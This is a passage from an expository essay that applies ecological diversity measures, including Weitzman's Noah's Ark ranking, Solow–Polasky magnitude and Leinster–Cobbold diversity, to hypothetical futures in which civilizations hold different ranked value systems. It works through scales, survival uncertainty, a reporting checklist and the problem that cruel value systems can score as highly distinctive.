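All the measures in the family use relative shares, so diversity would stay the same if a catastrophe halved every civilization's population. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a well-mixed forest, half of which burns down. Someone comparing futures would have to record the loss of life or resources separately.

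### What the similarity scale decides

A common way to turn distances into similarities is

$$Z_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/s}$$

where s is the similarity scale. A small s makes slightly different value systems count as almost completely separate, and a large s makes even distant ones count as partly the same. At order 2 with equal shares, the three futures score as follows:

| Scale s | Competitive | Two-bloc | Four-way |
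|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| 12 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

When s is 0.5, the measure is nearly a count of the powers, so three similar powers score higher than two opposed ones. The two-bloc future scores higher than the competitive one once s reaches about 0.9, and higher than the four-way one once s reaches about 6.3.

The ranking at s = 12 matches Rao's, as it must for large enough s. When s is much larger than the distances, exp(−d/s) is close to 1 − d/s. The expected similarity is then about 1 − Q/s and diversity is about 1 + Q/s, so diversity increases with Q.

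Some of these scales are more reasonable than others. At s = 12, exact opposites such as wkbg and gbkw have a similarity of 0.61, which is hard to accept for value systems that disagree about every pair of goods. Even at the crossing point of 6.3, opposites have a similarity of 0.39, so the four-way future's lead over the two-bloc future is fairly secure when shares are equal. The comparison between the two-bloc and competitive futures is much less secure, because it reverses at a scale where rankings one swap apart have a similarity of about 0.32, and people would disagree about whether wkbg and wkgb are more alike than that.

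One could instead define similarity as 1 − d/6, which avoids the exponential and is zero for exact opposites. At order 2, this turns Rao's measure, Q, into an effective number, 1/(1 − Q/6). The scores are 1.17 for the competitive future, 2.00 for the two-bloc future and 1.71 for the four-way future.

But the 6 is also a choice of scale. *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity* describes a conversion that rescales a table of distances using its smallest and largest entries. Applied to each future separately, it divides the competitive distances by 2, the two-bloc distance by 6 and the four-way distances by 4. The scores become 1.80, 2.00 and 2.67, so the four-way future now scores highest. This rescaling treats the largest disagreement in each future as total disagreement, so it can't be used to compare futures.

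### Solow and Polasky's measure

In 1994, the environmental scientists Andrew Solow and Stephen Polasky proposed a measure that uses a similarity scale but not shares. According to *Metric-like spaces as enriched categories* (2025), they wanted to capture a population's potential usefulness, for example as the source of a future cure for a disease. For this purpose, differences between species matter more than how common each one is. A similar argument applies to value systems if the reason to keep them is that someone may later learn from them, since one small community can keep a tradition available.

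The calculation assigns each member i a weight w<sub>i</sub> such that, for every i,

$$\sum_j Z_{ij}\,w_j = 1$$

The measure is the sum of the weights. A member similar to many others usually gets a low weight, because the others already supply much of the required total. With s = 1, gwkb, the middle power in the competitive future, gets a weight of 0.46, and gkwb and gwbk get 0.73 each, for a total of 1.92. The two-bloc future scores 2.00 and the four-way future 3.58. These scores are the same as at order 2 with equal shares, because within each of these futures every member is equally ordinary.

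Mathematicians later arrived at the same quantity by a different approach and named it magnitude. *The magnitude of a metric space* (2016) describes it as the effective number of points in a space at a particular scale. It also notes that some sets of distances have no suitable weights and that magnitude can behave counterintuitively. With Kendall distances and similarity exp(−d/s), suitable weights always exist, and adding a value system never lowers the score.

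This measure handles the middle power in the competitive future better than Weitzman's function does. Adding gwbk raises the score by 0.46 whether the world contains only gwkb or gkwb as well, so the contribution doesn't grow with the set. The middle power still adds 0.16 to the other two. The earlier argument that no measure could do both assumed that a pair's diversity rises in step with its distance. Here it levels off. It is 1.46 at distance 1 and 1.76 at distance 2, and it can never exceed 2.

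A drawback of this levelling off is that, at s = 1, the measure barely distinguishes a serious disagreement from complete opposition. A pair at distance 4 scores 1.96, and a pair at distance 6 scores 2.00.

Calculating the score only requires solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than Weitzman's recursion. Choosing which members to save is harder, and *Exact Dynamic Programming for Solow–Polasky Diversity Subset Selection on Lines and Staircases* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best subset is NP-hard for distances in general.

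### The shares that maximize diversity

Which of two worlds is more diverse can depend on the order q. But Leinster and Meckes proved that for any list of value systems with symmetric similarities, some division of shares maximizes diversity at every order at once, and the maximum is the same at every order.

In their example of a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog, the best division is 48 per cent newts and 26 per cent for each frog. For the competitive future with s = 1, the best division is 24 per cent for the middle power and 38 per cent for each of the others, which gives a score of 1.92 at every order q. With equal shares, the score falls from 1.91 at q = 0 to 1.73 as q grows.

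The theorem doesn't guarantee that every value system keeps a share. Consider wkbg and the three rankings one swap away from it, kwbg, wbkg and wkgb. With s = 2 and equal shares, the order 2 score is 1.62. The score is highest, at 1.73, when wkbg has no share and the other three have a third each. A planner who tried to maximize this measure would have a reason to eliminate the value system closest to all the others, even though that system might be the best basis for compromise between them.

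Leinster and Meckes defend this result for forests. If a forest has one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common, adding an eleventh species of pine makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so it seems reasonable to say that diversity falls and that removing the species would raise it. They add that anyone who values each species for itself should assign lower similarities. In the example, the best division includes wkbg whenever s is below about 1.44.

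This defence is reasonable if diversity describes the present mix. It is much less convincing for a measure of what a future preserves, because the oak could spread again but the lost pine could not return. Solow and Polasky's measure, which doesn't use shares, falls slightly, from 1.735 to 1.728, when wkbg disappears.

An analyst could report the maximum alongside the actual score. In the four-way future with s = 1, the maximum is 3.58 regardless of how the civilizations divide the world. The order 2 score is 1.06 when wkbg has 97 per cent. The difference is the amount of diversity the world would regain if the shares became equal again.

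### Diversity within and between civilizations

So far we have assumed that each civilization has one value system, but a singleton could contain many. The fixation index used for national cultures divides disagreement into disagreement within groups and disagreement between them. Ecologists do the same with Rao's measure, for example in *Different ecological processes determined the alpha and beta components*, a study of plants in Northwest China. The expected distance between two draws from the whole population equals the average expected distance within a community plus a term for differences between communities.

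Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, developed a version for effective numbers. Its total is the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of the whole population. The part within communities is the average diversity of each community on its own, and the part between them is the effective number of distinct communities. At order 1, the total is the product of the two parts. With s = 1 and equal shares, some possible worlds score as follows:

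| World | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton whose citizens are split equally among wkbg, kbgw, bgwk and gwkb | 3.58 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| Four uniform civilizations, one for each of those rankings | 1.00 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Three uniform growth-first powers | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Two powers, each split equally between wkbg and gbkw | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The pluralist singleton is as diverse as the four rival civilizations and nearly twice as diverse as the three growth-first powers, but its diversity is among its citizens, while the rivals' diversity is among the powers that make decisions. Someone who cares which lives and communities exist can use total diversity, but anyone concerned with which values control resources should use the diversity between powers, unless the singleton's citizens can influence what it does. This choice could matter a great deal, since the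 survey found that over nine tenths of present variation lies within countries.

Reeve and colleagues require that both components and the total stay the same when a community is split into parts with the same internal mix. If the singleton broke up into ten states with the same mix of values, the world's scores would not change. Some older ways of dividing diversity lack this property, so they could count the breakup as a change in diversity.

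Their framework also measures redundancy, which is how much of the whole population's diversity would survive if one community were destroyed. Redundancy is at its minimum of 1 when nothing outside the community resembles it. In the examples with uniform powers, each bloc in the two-bloc future scores 1.00 and each civilization in the four-way future scores 1.12. In the competitive future, the middle power, gwkb, scores 1.74 and the other two score 1.50, so gwkb is the most replaceable, as one would expect.

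The division can have more than two levels. *Converting quadratic entropy to diversity* (Smouse, Banks and Peakall, 2017) divides genetic diversity among alleles, individuals, populations and species. A similar scheme for values could use individuals, peoples and civilizations, which would reduce the need to choose one correct unit.

### Three axioms and their conflict with shares

The three requirements in *Measuring Diversity*, by Mironov and Prokhorenkova, are monotonicity (diversity rises with every distance), uniqueness (a new item is better than a duplicate) and continuity. They apply to collections with a fixed number of items. None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfies all three:

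| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | yes | no | yes |
| Leinster–Cobbold diversity | yes | no | yes |
| Largest distance | no | no | yes |
| Smallest distance | no | no | yes |
| Vendi Score, an entropy of the similarity table | no | no | yes |
| Share of items that are distinct | no | yes | no |
| Largest number of items more than a chosen distance apart | no | no | no |

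With equal shares for all items, Rao's measure is proportional to the average distance, so it fails uniqueness as well. If gwkb in the competitive future converts to gkwb, only two value systems are left, but Q remains 0.89. Weitzman's function isn't in their comparison. It satisfies uniqueness and continuity but not monotonicity, as Dowden complained.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, its value does not depend on which items have duplicates. If each item represents one per cent of the four-way future, such a measure must give a world with 97 copies of wkbg and one of each other ranking the same diversity as a world with 25 copies of each. No measure that uses shares to distinguish these worlds can satisfy both axioms. Rao's measure and Leinster and Cobbold's therefore fail because they take shares into account, which some people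 want a measure to do. The axioms are a poor test for someone who wants to know how much of the world each value system governs, though they suit someone who wants to know which ones survive.

Even within that first purpose, the axioms don't determine the ranking. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three. One takes the largest product of pairwise distances among groups of each size, then adds up those products. It gives 4 for the competitive future, 6 for the two-bloc future and 1,336 for the four-way future. Dividing every distance by 6, so that exact opposites are 1 apart, changes the scores to 0.34, 1.00 and 0.86, and the two-bloc future then ranks first. Dowden's requirement that the unit of distance not affect the ranking would exclude this measure.

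Their other measure gradually raises a minimum distance. At each level, it finds the largest group whose members are all at least that far apart and adds the distances within that group to the score. The three futures score 6, 36 and 64, and the four-way future ranks first whatever the unit. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, but this matters little for a handful of doctrines.

*Geometric Kernel Diversity*, the October 2026 proposal for Euclidean distances, is easier to compute. It places a hill of volume 1 around each item and measures the total volume the hills cover. Volume shared by overlapping hills counts once, so duplicates add nothing and an item's contribution never rises as the set grows. The score lies between 1 and the number of distinct items. It can be computed exactly and quickly in up to three dimensions, and approximated quickly in more. No one yet knows whether any measure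 can satisfy the axioms for all kinds of distances and still be fast to compute.

The width of the hills, σ, plays the same role as the similarity scale. For items on a line, the score is

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\Delta_i^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between one item and the next. The three competitive powers lie on a line with two gaps of 1, and the two blocs are separated by one gap of 6. With σ = 1, the two-bloc future is slightly more diverse, at 1.95 against 1.89. With σ = 0.5, the competitive future leads by 2.41 to 1.99.

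## Comparing two futures when survival is uncertain

Every score so far has assumed that we know which value systems a future contains. Forecasts are rarely that definite. The four-way future might keep all four civilizations, lose three of them in a war or end with nobody left. Expected diversity averages over such outcomes, weighting the diversity of each possible set of survivors by its probability:

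$$E[V] = \sum_{S} P(S)\,V(S)$$

If nothing survives, V is 0.

### Fifteen cranes

Weitzman did this calculation for the fifteen species of crane. He took each species' 50-year extinction probability, P<sub>i</sub>, from the experts' estimates. They largely agreed on which species were more endangered, but less on the exact probabilities. He assumed that a species' risk is the same in every 50-year period and doesn't depend on what happens to the other species. The probability that a species survives t periods is then (1 − P<sub>i</sub>)<sup>t</sup>, and the probability of any pattern of survival and extinction is a product of such terms. For three species, the probability that i and j survive t periods while k dies out is

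$$(1-P_i)^t\,(1-P_j)^t\,\left(1-(1-P_k)^t\right)$$

He calculated V for every possible set of survivors from the genetic distances, with a base value of 680, and added up expected diversity over all future periods:

$$\sum_t \alpha^t \sum_Q P(Q,t)\,V(Q)$$

Here P(Q, t) is the probability that Q is the set of survivors after t periods, and α is a discount factor that gives later periods less weight. Weitzman used a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which makes α about 0.29. Discount rates between 1 and 5 per cent changed the numbers but not the overall pattern of results.

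He then calculated how much this total would rise if one species' extinction probability fell slightly. He called this increase the species' marginal diversity and scaled the fifteen values to add up to 100. A second indicator, conservation potential, measures the gain from making a species completely safe.

| Crane | Extinction probability | Distance to nearest relative | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
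|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 0.06 | 86 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 0.01 | 114 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 0.35 | 107 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| White-naped | 0.21 | 71 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Black crowned | 0.19 | 86 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Wattled | 0.23 | 103 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Whooping | 0.35 | 29 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 0.29 | 24 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Eurasian | 0.02 | 7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The sandhill crane is the safest of the fifteen species, but it has the second-highest marginal diversity because it has no close relative that could replace it. Raising its survival probability from 0.99 to 0.995 would increase expected diversity more than the same increase for any other species except the grey crowned crane. But its conservation potential is close to zero because there is very little risk left to remove. The Siberian crane has by far the highest conservation potential because it is both endangered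 and distinctive.

### Helping the safer of two relatives

The grey crowned and black crowned cranes are close relatives, 86 apart, and each is at least 336 from every other crane. The black crowned crane is three times as likely to go extinct, but its marginal diversity is much lower.

To explain this, Weitzman imagines taking 0.01 of survival probability from the black crowned crane and giving it to the grey. The expected number of surviving species stays the same. The probability that both die out falls from 0.0114 to 0.01, and the probability that both survive falls by the same amount, from 0.7614 to 0.76. If both die out, their whole lineage is lost and diversity falls by at least 336. Having both instead of one adds only about 86. The transfer therefore raises expected diversity, even though it moves survival probability from the endangered species to the safe one.

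The two cranes look almost interchangeable partly because Weitzman had few measurements for the black crowned crane and derived most of its distances from those of the grey crowned crane. He reports that other reasonable ways of estimating the missing distances made no substantial difference.

The same thing happens with value systems. In the earlier tree, wkbg and kbwg are 2 apart, and both are 4 from bgwk. Suppose bgwk is certain to survive, wkbg has a 90 per cent chance and kbwg has a 40 per cent chance. Raising wkbg's chance by one percentage point adds 0.032 to expected diversity, while raising kbwg's by the same amount adds only 0.022. The gain from kbwg is smaller because wkbg will probably survive too, in which case kbwg adds only 2.

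However, this assumes that reducing the risk by a percentage point costs the same for both species. Weitzman thought it more plausible that a high risk is cheaper to reduce than a low one. If the cost of removing a point of risk is inversely proportional to the risk, conservation potential is the right indicator, and the black crowned crane scores higher, at 11.3 against 5.8. He still took the example as a warning against spending nothing on a species until it is nearly extinct, which is how he described American policy at the time.

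### The worth of having any value system at all

In the four-way future, suppose each civilization has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving. All sixteen possible outcomes are then equally likely:

| Survivors | Number of outcomes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 4 | d0 |
| Two neighbours in the cycle | 4 | d0 + 3 |
| Two opposites in the cycle | 2 | d0 + 4 |
| Three | 4 | d0 + 7 |
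| All four | 1 | d0 + 10 |

The uncertain four-way future has an average diversity of (15 d0 + 58)/16, or 0.9375 d0 + 3.625. A locked-in future that is certain to last has a diversity of d0. The uncertain future is more diverse on average only if 3.625 is more than 0.0625 d0, which means d0 must be below 58.

If the four civilizations instead survive or die out together, for instance because the main danger is a war that would kill everyone, expected diversity is 0.5(d0 + 10). The limit on d0 then falls from 58 to 10, even though each civilization is as likely to survive as before.

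The limit is even more sensitive to the survival probability:

| Chance that each civilization survives | Four-way beats locked-in if d0 is below (independent survival) | Four-way beats locked-in if d0 is below (all or none) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 87,642 | 90 |

The constant d0 is the difference in diversity between a world with one value system and a world with none. It cancels out of the comparison when both futures are certain to contain someone, but not when either could be empty. Expected diversity is then d0 times the probability that at least one value system survives, plus the expected contribution from differences among the survivors. Losing the last civilization would not reduce diversity if d0 were 0. With a d0 of 58, having one value system rather than none adds nearly ten times the distance between exact opposites.

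We can't get d0 from the distances, which only compare value systems with each other. In the crane study, the choice of d0 hardly mattered for the first 50 years, because by Weitzman's figures the chance that all fifteen species would die out in that time was less than one in a quadrillion. For civilizations that share a planet, the chance of total loss isn't negligible, so the analyst's choice of d0 largely determines which future scores higher.

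In an attribute-based measure, the base value depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose. With the twelve equally weighted pairwise comparisons, the base value is 6. The four-way future then has an expected score of 8.5 if the value systems survive independently and 6 if they all survive or perish together, so it beats the locked-in future in the first case and ties with it in the second. But anyone who thinks total extinction is worse than these weights imply can add an attribute that every value system has, such as "ranks all four goods", and give it any weight. Changing that weight has the same effect as changing d0. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, call the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in preserving biodiversity, and d0 is a good example of it.

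If the locked-in regime has at least a 6.25 per cent chance of ending with no survivors, the four-way future with independent survival is better whatever the value of d0, because it is at least as likely to leave someone alive. An analyst should therefore estimate each future's risk of total extinction before arguing about d0.

### Noah's ranking

A planner usually has to choose among projects, not whole futures. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines Noah with an ark too small for every species. A place on the ark raises a species' chance of survival, and Noah wants a simple list that tells him whom to board next. The ranking rule described earlier gives species i the score

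$$R_i = (D_i + U_i)\,\frac{\Delta P_i}{C_i}$$

where ΔP<sub>i</sub> is the gain in survival probability, C<sub>i</sub> is the cost, U<sub>i</sub> is direct utility, and distinctiveness, D<sub>i</sub>, is the rate at which expected diversity rises with the species' survival probability. Noah boards species in order of R until the ark is full.

The value system wkbg has a 90 per cent chance of survival and a D of 3.2, while kbwg has a 40 per cent chance and a D of 2.2. Suppose the same money could raise the chance of wkbg by 5 percentage points or the chance of kbwg by 30. Without direct utility, wkbg scores 0.16 per unit of cost and kbwg scores 0.66, so the more endangered value system has priority. If the planner gives kbwg no direct utility, wkbg needs a direct utility above 10 to overtake it. U and D have to be in the same units, so the planner is also deciding how many reversed pairs of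 goods a better value system is worth.

The best solution to Noah's problem, as Marginal Revolution quotes Weitzman, is to spend the whole budget on maximal protection for a favoured group of species and leave the rest with the minimum. At most one species, the one at which the money runs out, gets a level of protection in between.

The reason is that relatives are partial substitutes. Suppose bgwk is safe, wkbg and kbwg will both die out without help, and the budget can raise their survival probabilities by 100 percentage points in total. Expected diversity is d0 + 3.5 if each gets 50 points and d0 + 4 if one gets all 100. Compared with saving one for certain, the even split has a 25 per cent chance of saving both, which adds only 2, and a 25 per cent chance of losing both, which reduces diversity by 4.

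The all-or-nothing result assumes that each extra point costs the same. In *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014) warn that the result may fail when costs vary, and cite evidence that each extra point of protection for threatened Australian birds costs more as extinction risk approaches zero. If every point above 50 cost three times as much in the example, the whole budget would buy only 67 points for a single value system, worth 2.7, and the even split would be better.

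### When one survivor threatens another

Weitzman's ranking treats each species' survival as separate. According to Courtois and colleagues, this makes it better suited to filling a zoo or a gene bank than to managing animals that eat one another. The objection is at least as strong for rival powers. Their model makes each survival probability depend on the others:

$$P_i = q_i + x_i + \sum_{h \neq i} r_{ih}\,P_h$$

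Here q<sub>i</sub> is i's chance of survival with no protection and no neighbours, and x<sub>i</sub> is the protection it gets. r<sub>ih</sub> is the change in i's chance per unit change in h's, so it is negative if h is a threat to i. Courtois and colleagues solve these equations together and credit each project with its effects on everyone.

Suppose raising an expansionist power's survival probability is worth 6 per unit, counting distinctiveness and direct utility, and raising its peaceful neighbour's is worth 5. Helping either one costs the same and raises its survival probability by the same amount. If the two don't affect each other, the expansionist has priority. Now suppose any increase in the expansionist's survival probability lowers its neighbour's by half as much, while the neighbour has no effect on the expansionist. Helping the expansionist is then worth 6 − (0.5 × 5) = 3.5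 per unit, so the neighbour has priority.

In general, if power 1 is worth k times as much as power 2, with k above 1, the ranking reverses when

$$k < \frac{1-r_{21}}{1-r_{12}}$$

If two rivals harm each other equally, the right-hand side is 1 and their order stays the same. Courtois and colleagues apply the condition to a predator and prey of similar value. The prey should have priority, because more prey also means more food for the predator.

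Protecting a civilization can even reduce expected diversity. Suppose one civilization in the four-way future takes 0.4 points of survival probability from each of the other three for every point it gains, and there are no other interactions. The others then lose 1.2 points in total for each point it gains. All four are equally distinctive, so protecting it lowers expected diversity whatever d0 is.

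The choice of diversity function also affects which value system should get help. Mulier and colleagues compared expected Weitzman diversity with a version of Rao's measure that uses survival probabilities in place of shares. For three interacting species, the two measures largely agreed when the species differed in their distances or interactions. When the species differed only in their own chances of survival, Weitzman's function tended to favour the robust ones and Rao's the fragile ones. Similarly, when bgwk is safe, Weitzman's function favours helping wkbg, the likely survivor, and Rao's favours helping the endangered kbwg. Rao's measure counts the distance between two value systems only if both survive, and helping kbwg raises the chance of that more than helping wkbg does.

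Even the improved ranking leaves out an important kind of dependence. It lets one power change another's chances, but it then multiplies those chances as if the final outcomes were independent. In a war to the death, they aren't. Suppose each bloc in the two-bloc future has a 50 per cent chance of surviving:

| How the blocs' fates are linked | Expected diversity |
|---|---|
| Exactly one survives | d0 |
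| Independent | 0.75 d0 + 1.5 |
| Both survive or neither does | 0.5 d0 + 3 |

The war that always leaves a victor scores highest if d0 is above 6, and the shared fate does if it is below 6. The threshold is the distance between the blocs, because at that value saving the last survivor is worth as much as keeping a second one. An analyst therefore needs the probability of each possible set of survivors, not just a separate forecast for each power. Weitzman noted that his method could handle interactions if someone specified these joint probabilities. O'Connor (2026) observes in *The Untapped Potential of Food Webs in Systematic Conservation Planning* that conservation planners still rarely account explicitly for interactions between species in planning protected areas.

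### One date or a whole history

Expected diversity also depends on when we measure it. We could use the diversity at some final date, the sum over every period, as Weitzman did, or the diversity of the set of all value systems that anyone ever held. Here are four possible histories, each lasting four centuries:

| History | At the end | Sum over four centuries | All value systems ever held |
|---|---|---|---|
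| wkbg throughout | d0 | 4 d0 | d0 |
| One value system per century, in the order of the cycle | d0 | 4 d0 | d0 + 10 |
| All four in the first century, then only wkbg | d0 | 4 d0 + 10 | d0 + 10 |
| Only wkbg for three centuries, then all four | d0 + 10 | 4 d0 + 10 | d0 + 10 |

The final date is the natural choice if the aim is to keep options open for whoever lives then. The sum is better if diversity is good for the people who live alongside it. The last column suits someone who thinks of history as a record of what minds have tried to achieve, but it counts every value system fully, however briefly it lasted. It also doesn't distinguish a world that loses its diversity early from one that gains it late.

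Discounting breaks the tie in the sum between the last two histories. The fourth century begins 300 years after the first, so at 1 per cent a year its 10 extra units count as about 0.5. They count as 0.006 at Weitzman's 2.5 per cent and practically disappear at 5 per cent. The crane results were stable across the same range of rates, but that stability doesn't carry over to comparisons of the distant future, because even a modest rate makes everything after a few centuries almost irrelevant.

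A lower discount rate also makes the total depend more on units that are already safe. On Weitzman's assumption of constant risk, the sandhill crane would last about 5,000 years on average and the Siberian crane about 116. With no discounting, any future that is certain to last forever has an infinite total, however uniform it is, so we would have to compare something else, such as average diversity per century.

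Weitzman's model also leaves out change. Species disappear one by one and no new ones appear, so every possible set of survivors is a subset of today's species. Value systems can drift as well as disappear. If a people that held wkbg comes to hold kwbg, the people has survived but its old value system hasn't, unless someone else still holds it. To account for this, the analyst needs probabilities for sets that include value systems nobody holds yet.

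Random drift can reduce or increase diversity, depending on how far apart the powers start. Suppose both blocs in the two-bloc future drift at random for so long that each is equally likely to end up with any of the 24 rankings. They would then disagree about each pair of goods half the time, so their expected distance would fall from 6 to 3. Two growth-first powers that start 1 apart would also end up 3 apart on average. A lock-in therefore preserves more difference than long random drift would, on average, only if it occurs while the powers are more than 3 apart.

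### A test that needs no agreed weights

Some comparisons don't require anyone to settle the weights. In an attribute-based measure, a future's expected diversity is

$$E[v] = \sum_A \lambda_A \Pr(A \text{ is realized})$$

If every attribute on the list is at least as likely to be realized in one future as in another, the first future is at least as diverse whatever the weights, because no weight is negative. Nehring and Puppe call this condition indirect stochastic dominance. Conversely, they report that if someone's choices between uncertain futures maximize the expected value of some function and always respect this condition, the function must be a sum of non-negative attribute weights.

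The table below compares a two-bloc future that is certain to last with the four-way future in which each civilization has an independent 50 per cent chance:

| Attribute | Two-bloc | Four-way |
|---|---|---|
| w above k, k above b, b above g, g above w | 1 | 0.875 each |
| The reverse of each of these | 1 | 0.5 each |
| w above b, b above w, k above g, g above k | 1 | 0.75 each |
| Welfare first, growth first | 1 | 0.5 each |
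| Knowledge first, beauty first | 0 | 0.5 each |

The two-bloc future passes the test on pairwise comparisons because its blocs are certain to make all twelve comparisons. The four-way future cannot rank higher, however the comparisons are weighted and whatever the civilizations' chances of survival.

The two-bloc future fails on top choices because neither bloc puts knowledge or beauty first. The four-way future also fails, because it might lose welfare or growth as a first priority. With equal weights, both futures have an expected score of 2. Giving slightly more weight to knowledge and beauty favors the four-way future, while giving slightly more to welfare and growth favors the two blocs.

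The test gets harder to pass as the list of attributes grows. If the list includes every conceivable attribute and both futures are certain, one future passes against the other only if it contains all of the other's value systems.

A world can also pass the test and still score lower on Weitzman's function. Suppose gwkb, the middle power in the competitive future, is certain to survive. In one world, a coin toss decides which of gkwb and gwbk survives with it. In the other, the coin toss decides whether both survive or neither does. The first world passes the test for every conceivable attribute, because an attribute that gkwb and gwbk share but gwkb lacks is certain to survive there and has only a 50 per cent chance in the second world. But Weitzman's function gives the first world d0 + 1 and the second d0 + 1.5, because gwbk adds more when gkwb is present, which is the rise in contributions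 described earlier. Anyone who finds the test compelling has a reason to use an attribute-based measure when survival is uncertain.

### A checklist for reporting a comparison

An analyst who claims that one future preserves more diversity than another should report how the claim holds up under these changes:

1. **Unit.** Repeat the calculation with finer and coarser units, and check whether the survival probabilities still make sense for them.
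2. **Distance.** Use at least one distance that counts all disagreements and one that emphasizes first priorities.
3. **Function.** Compare Weitzman's function with an attribute-based measure, and apply the dominance test.
4. **Base value.** Give the value of d0 at which the verdict changes, not just the verdict for one d0.
5. **Joint survival.** State whether the units' fates are independent, shared or opposed.
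6. **Time.** State the date or period and the discount rate.

The next table applies the first five checks to the uncertain four-way future at a single date. The baseline row uses Weitzman's function with Kendall distances and independent 50 per cent chances of survival, and every other row changes one thing.

| Change | Against a certain two-bloc future | Against a certain locked-in future |
|---|---|---|
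| None | Two-bloc wins for every d0 | Four-way wins if d0 is below 58 |
| Unit: two like-minded states in each civilization, each with its own 50 per cent chance | Four-way wins if d0 is below 210 | Four-way wins if d0 is below 1,746 |
| Distance: footrule or top-weighted | Two-bloc wins for every d0 | Four-way wins if d0 is below 116 |
| Distance: top good only | Four-way wins if d0 is below 1 | Four-way wins if d0 is below 17 |
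| Function: pairwise comparisons realized | Two-bloc wins, 12 to 8.5 | Four-way wins, 8.5 to 6 |
| Function: top choices realized | Tie at 2 | Four-way wins, 2 to 1 |
| Joint survival: all or none | Two-bloc wins for every d0 | Four-way wins if d0 is below 10 |

Changing the unit has the largest effect. Duplicates add nothing to a set that is certain to survive, but when survival is uncertain, a second state with the same ranking raises that ranking's chance of survival from 50 to 75 per cent. In both columns, the result depends on the row. However, the certain two-bloc future scores higher than the certain locked-in future in every row, because it contains both wkbg and its exact opposite.

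## Deciding how much the number should count

If one future still scores higher after an analyst has gone through the whole checklist, that is a reason to prefer it only if the extra diversity is worth having. It may not be, because some value systems are both highly distinctive and terrible.

### A power that prizes cruelty

Including cruelty (c) as a fifth outcome alongside the four goods shows how much such a value system can add. Both blocs in the two-bloc future put cruelty last, so their rankings are wkbgc and gbkwc, which are still 6 apart. A third power that also puts cruelty last adds at most 3 to Weitzman's function, however it ranks the goods. If it puts cruelty first, it adds 7 or 8. For example, cwkbg is 4 from the first bloc and 10 from the second, which brings the total to d0 + 14.

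Other functions also favour the cruel power. One counts the pairwise comparisons that at least one power makes. The blocs already make every comparison among the four goods, so another humane power adds nothing and a cruel one adds 4. The similarity-based measure from Solow and Polasky's *Measuring biological diversity* (1994) levels off as distances grow. With s = 1, the cruel power cwkbg adds 0.96 and the most distinctive humane power adds 0.82, so the gap narrows but the cruel power still adds more.

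Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, discuss similar objections to valuing other kinds of diversity. For example, a healthy population becomes more diverse if some people fall ill, and a rich one if some become poor. Baum and Owe reply that these examples vary the amount of a good thing, whereas people who value diversity usually care about having different types of thing. This reply doesn't help with cruelty, because prizing cruelty is a different type of aim, not just less concern for welfare.

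Baum and Owe also ask whether it would be better for three people in excruciating pain to suffer three types of pain or only one. They find the question hard but tentatively prefer one type. If they are right, variety among bad things makes matters worse, and a second cruel doctrine would do more harm the more it differed from the first.

### What each response costs

The simplest response is to exclude abhorrent value systems before calculating anything. But people disagree about which ones are abhorrent, so the moral views of whoever does the excluding can decide most of the comparison. For example, a holder of wkbg might think putting growth first is monstrous, because it sacrifices living people to expansion. If we exclude every growth-first power, the competitive future is empty and scores 0. The two-bloc future falls to d0 and ties with the locked-in one, and the four-way future falls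 only to d0 + 7.

Another response is to keep every value system in the diversity score and add a separate term for its direct worth. Weitzman allowed for this with the cranes, and wrote that the second term could "always be added on later, with predictable consequences". The consequences are less predictable when the term can be negative. Suppose cgbkw has a direct worth of −9. It adds 8 to the diversity of the two-bloc future, for a net loss of 1, but it adds 10 to the diversity of a world that contains only wkbgc, for a net gain of 1. Adding the same cruel power would therefore make one humane world worse and another better. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the penalty alone would then determine the result.

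In the attribute approach, we can give bad attributes no weight. Nehring and Puppe rule out negative weights, so an attribute such as "ranks cruelty above welfare" can't count against a world. Suppose the four comparisons that favour cruelty have a weight of 0 and the other sixteen have a weight of 1. Adding cwkbg to a world that holds wkbgc then contributes 0, while adding wkbgc to a world that holds cwkbg contributes 4. This asymmetry is attractive, but Weitzman's function can't reproduce it because the function needs distances that are the same in both directions. The cruel power also still gets full credit for its other preferences. In a world that contains only wkbgc, cgbkw adds 6, as much as the humane gbkwc would.

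Finally, we can accept the high score as a description but deny that it is a reason to prefer one set over another. Bossert and colleagues take this position, treating diversity as one of several criteria for assessing a set. They point out that less diversity can be better, for instance when a coalition becomes more cohesive by admitting a member with very similar views. On this view, "this future preserves more diversity" is not by itself an argument for that future. Anyone who uses it as one must also explain why this kind of diversity is good.

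All four responses need a moral judgement. Reporting diversity and direct worth separately at least lets readers see where that judgement enters, so someone with different values can replace the figure for worth without recalculating diversity. Readers still have to decide how to trade one off against the other, which depends on what they want the diversity for.

### Libraries, cures and crops

In Weitzman's account of Noah's problem, as Marginal Revolution describes it, each species is a library with some books that no other library has and some that others also have. When a library burns down, the world loses only the books with no surviving copy, so diversity is the number of different books across all the libraries.

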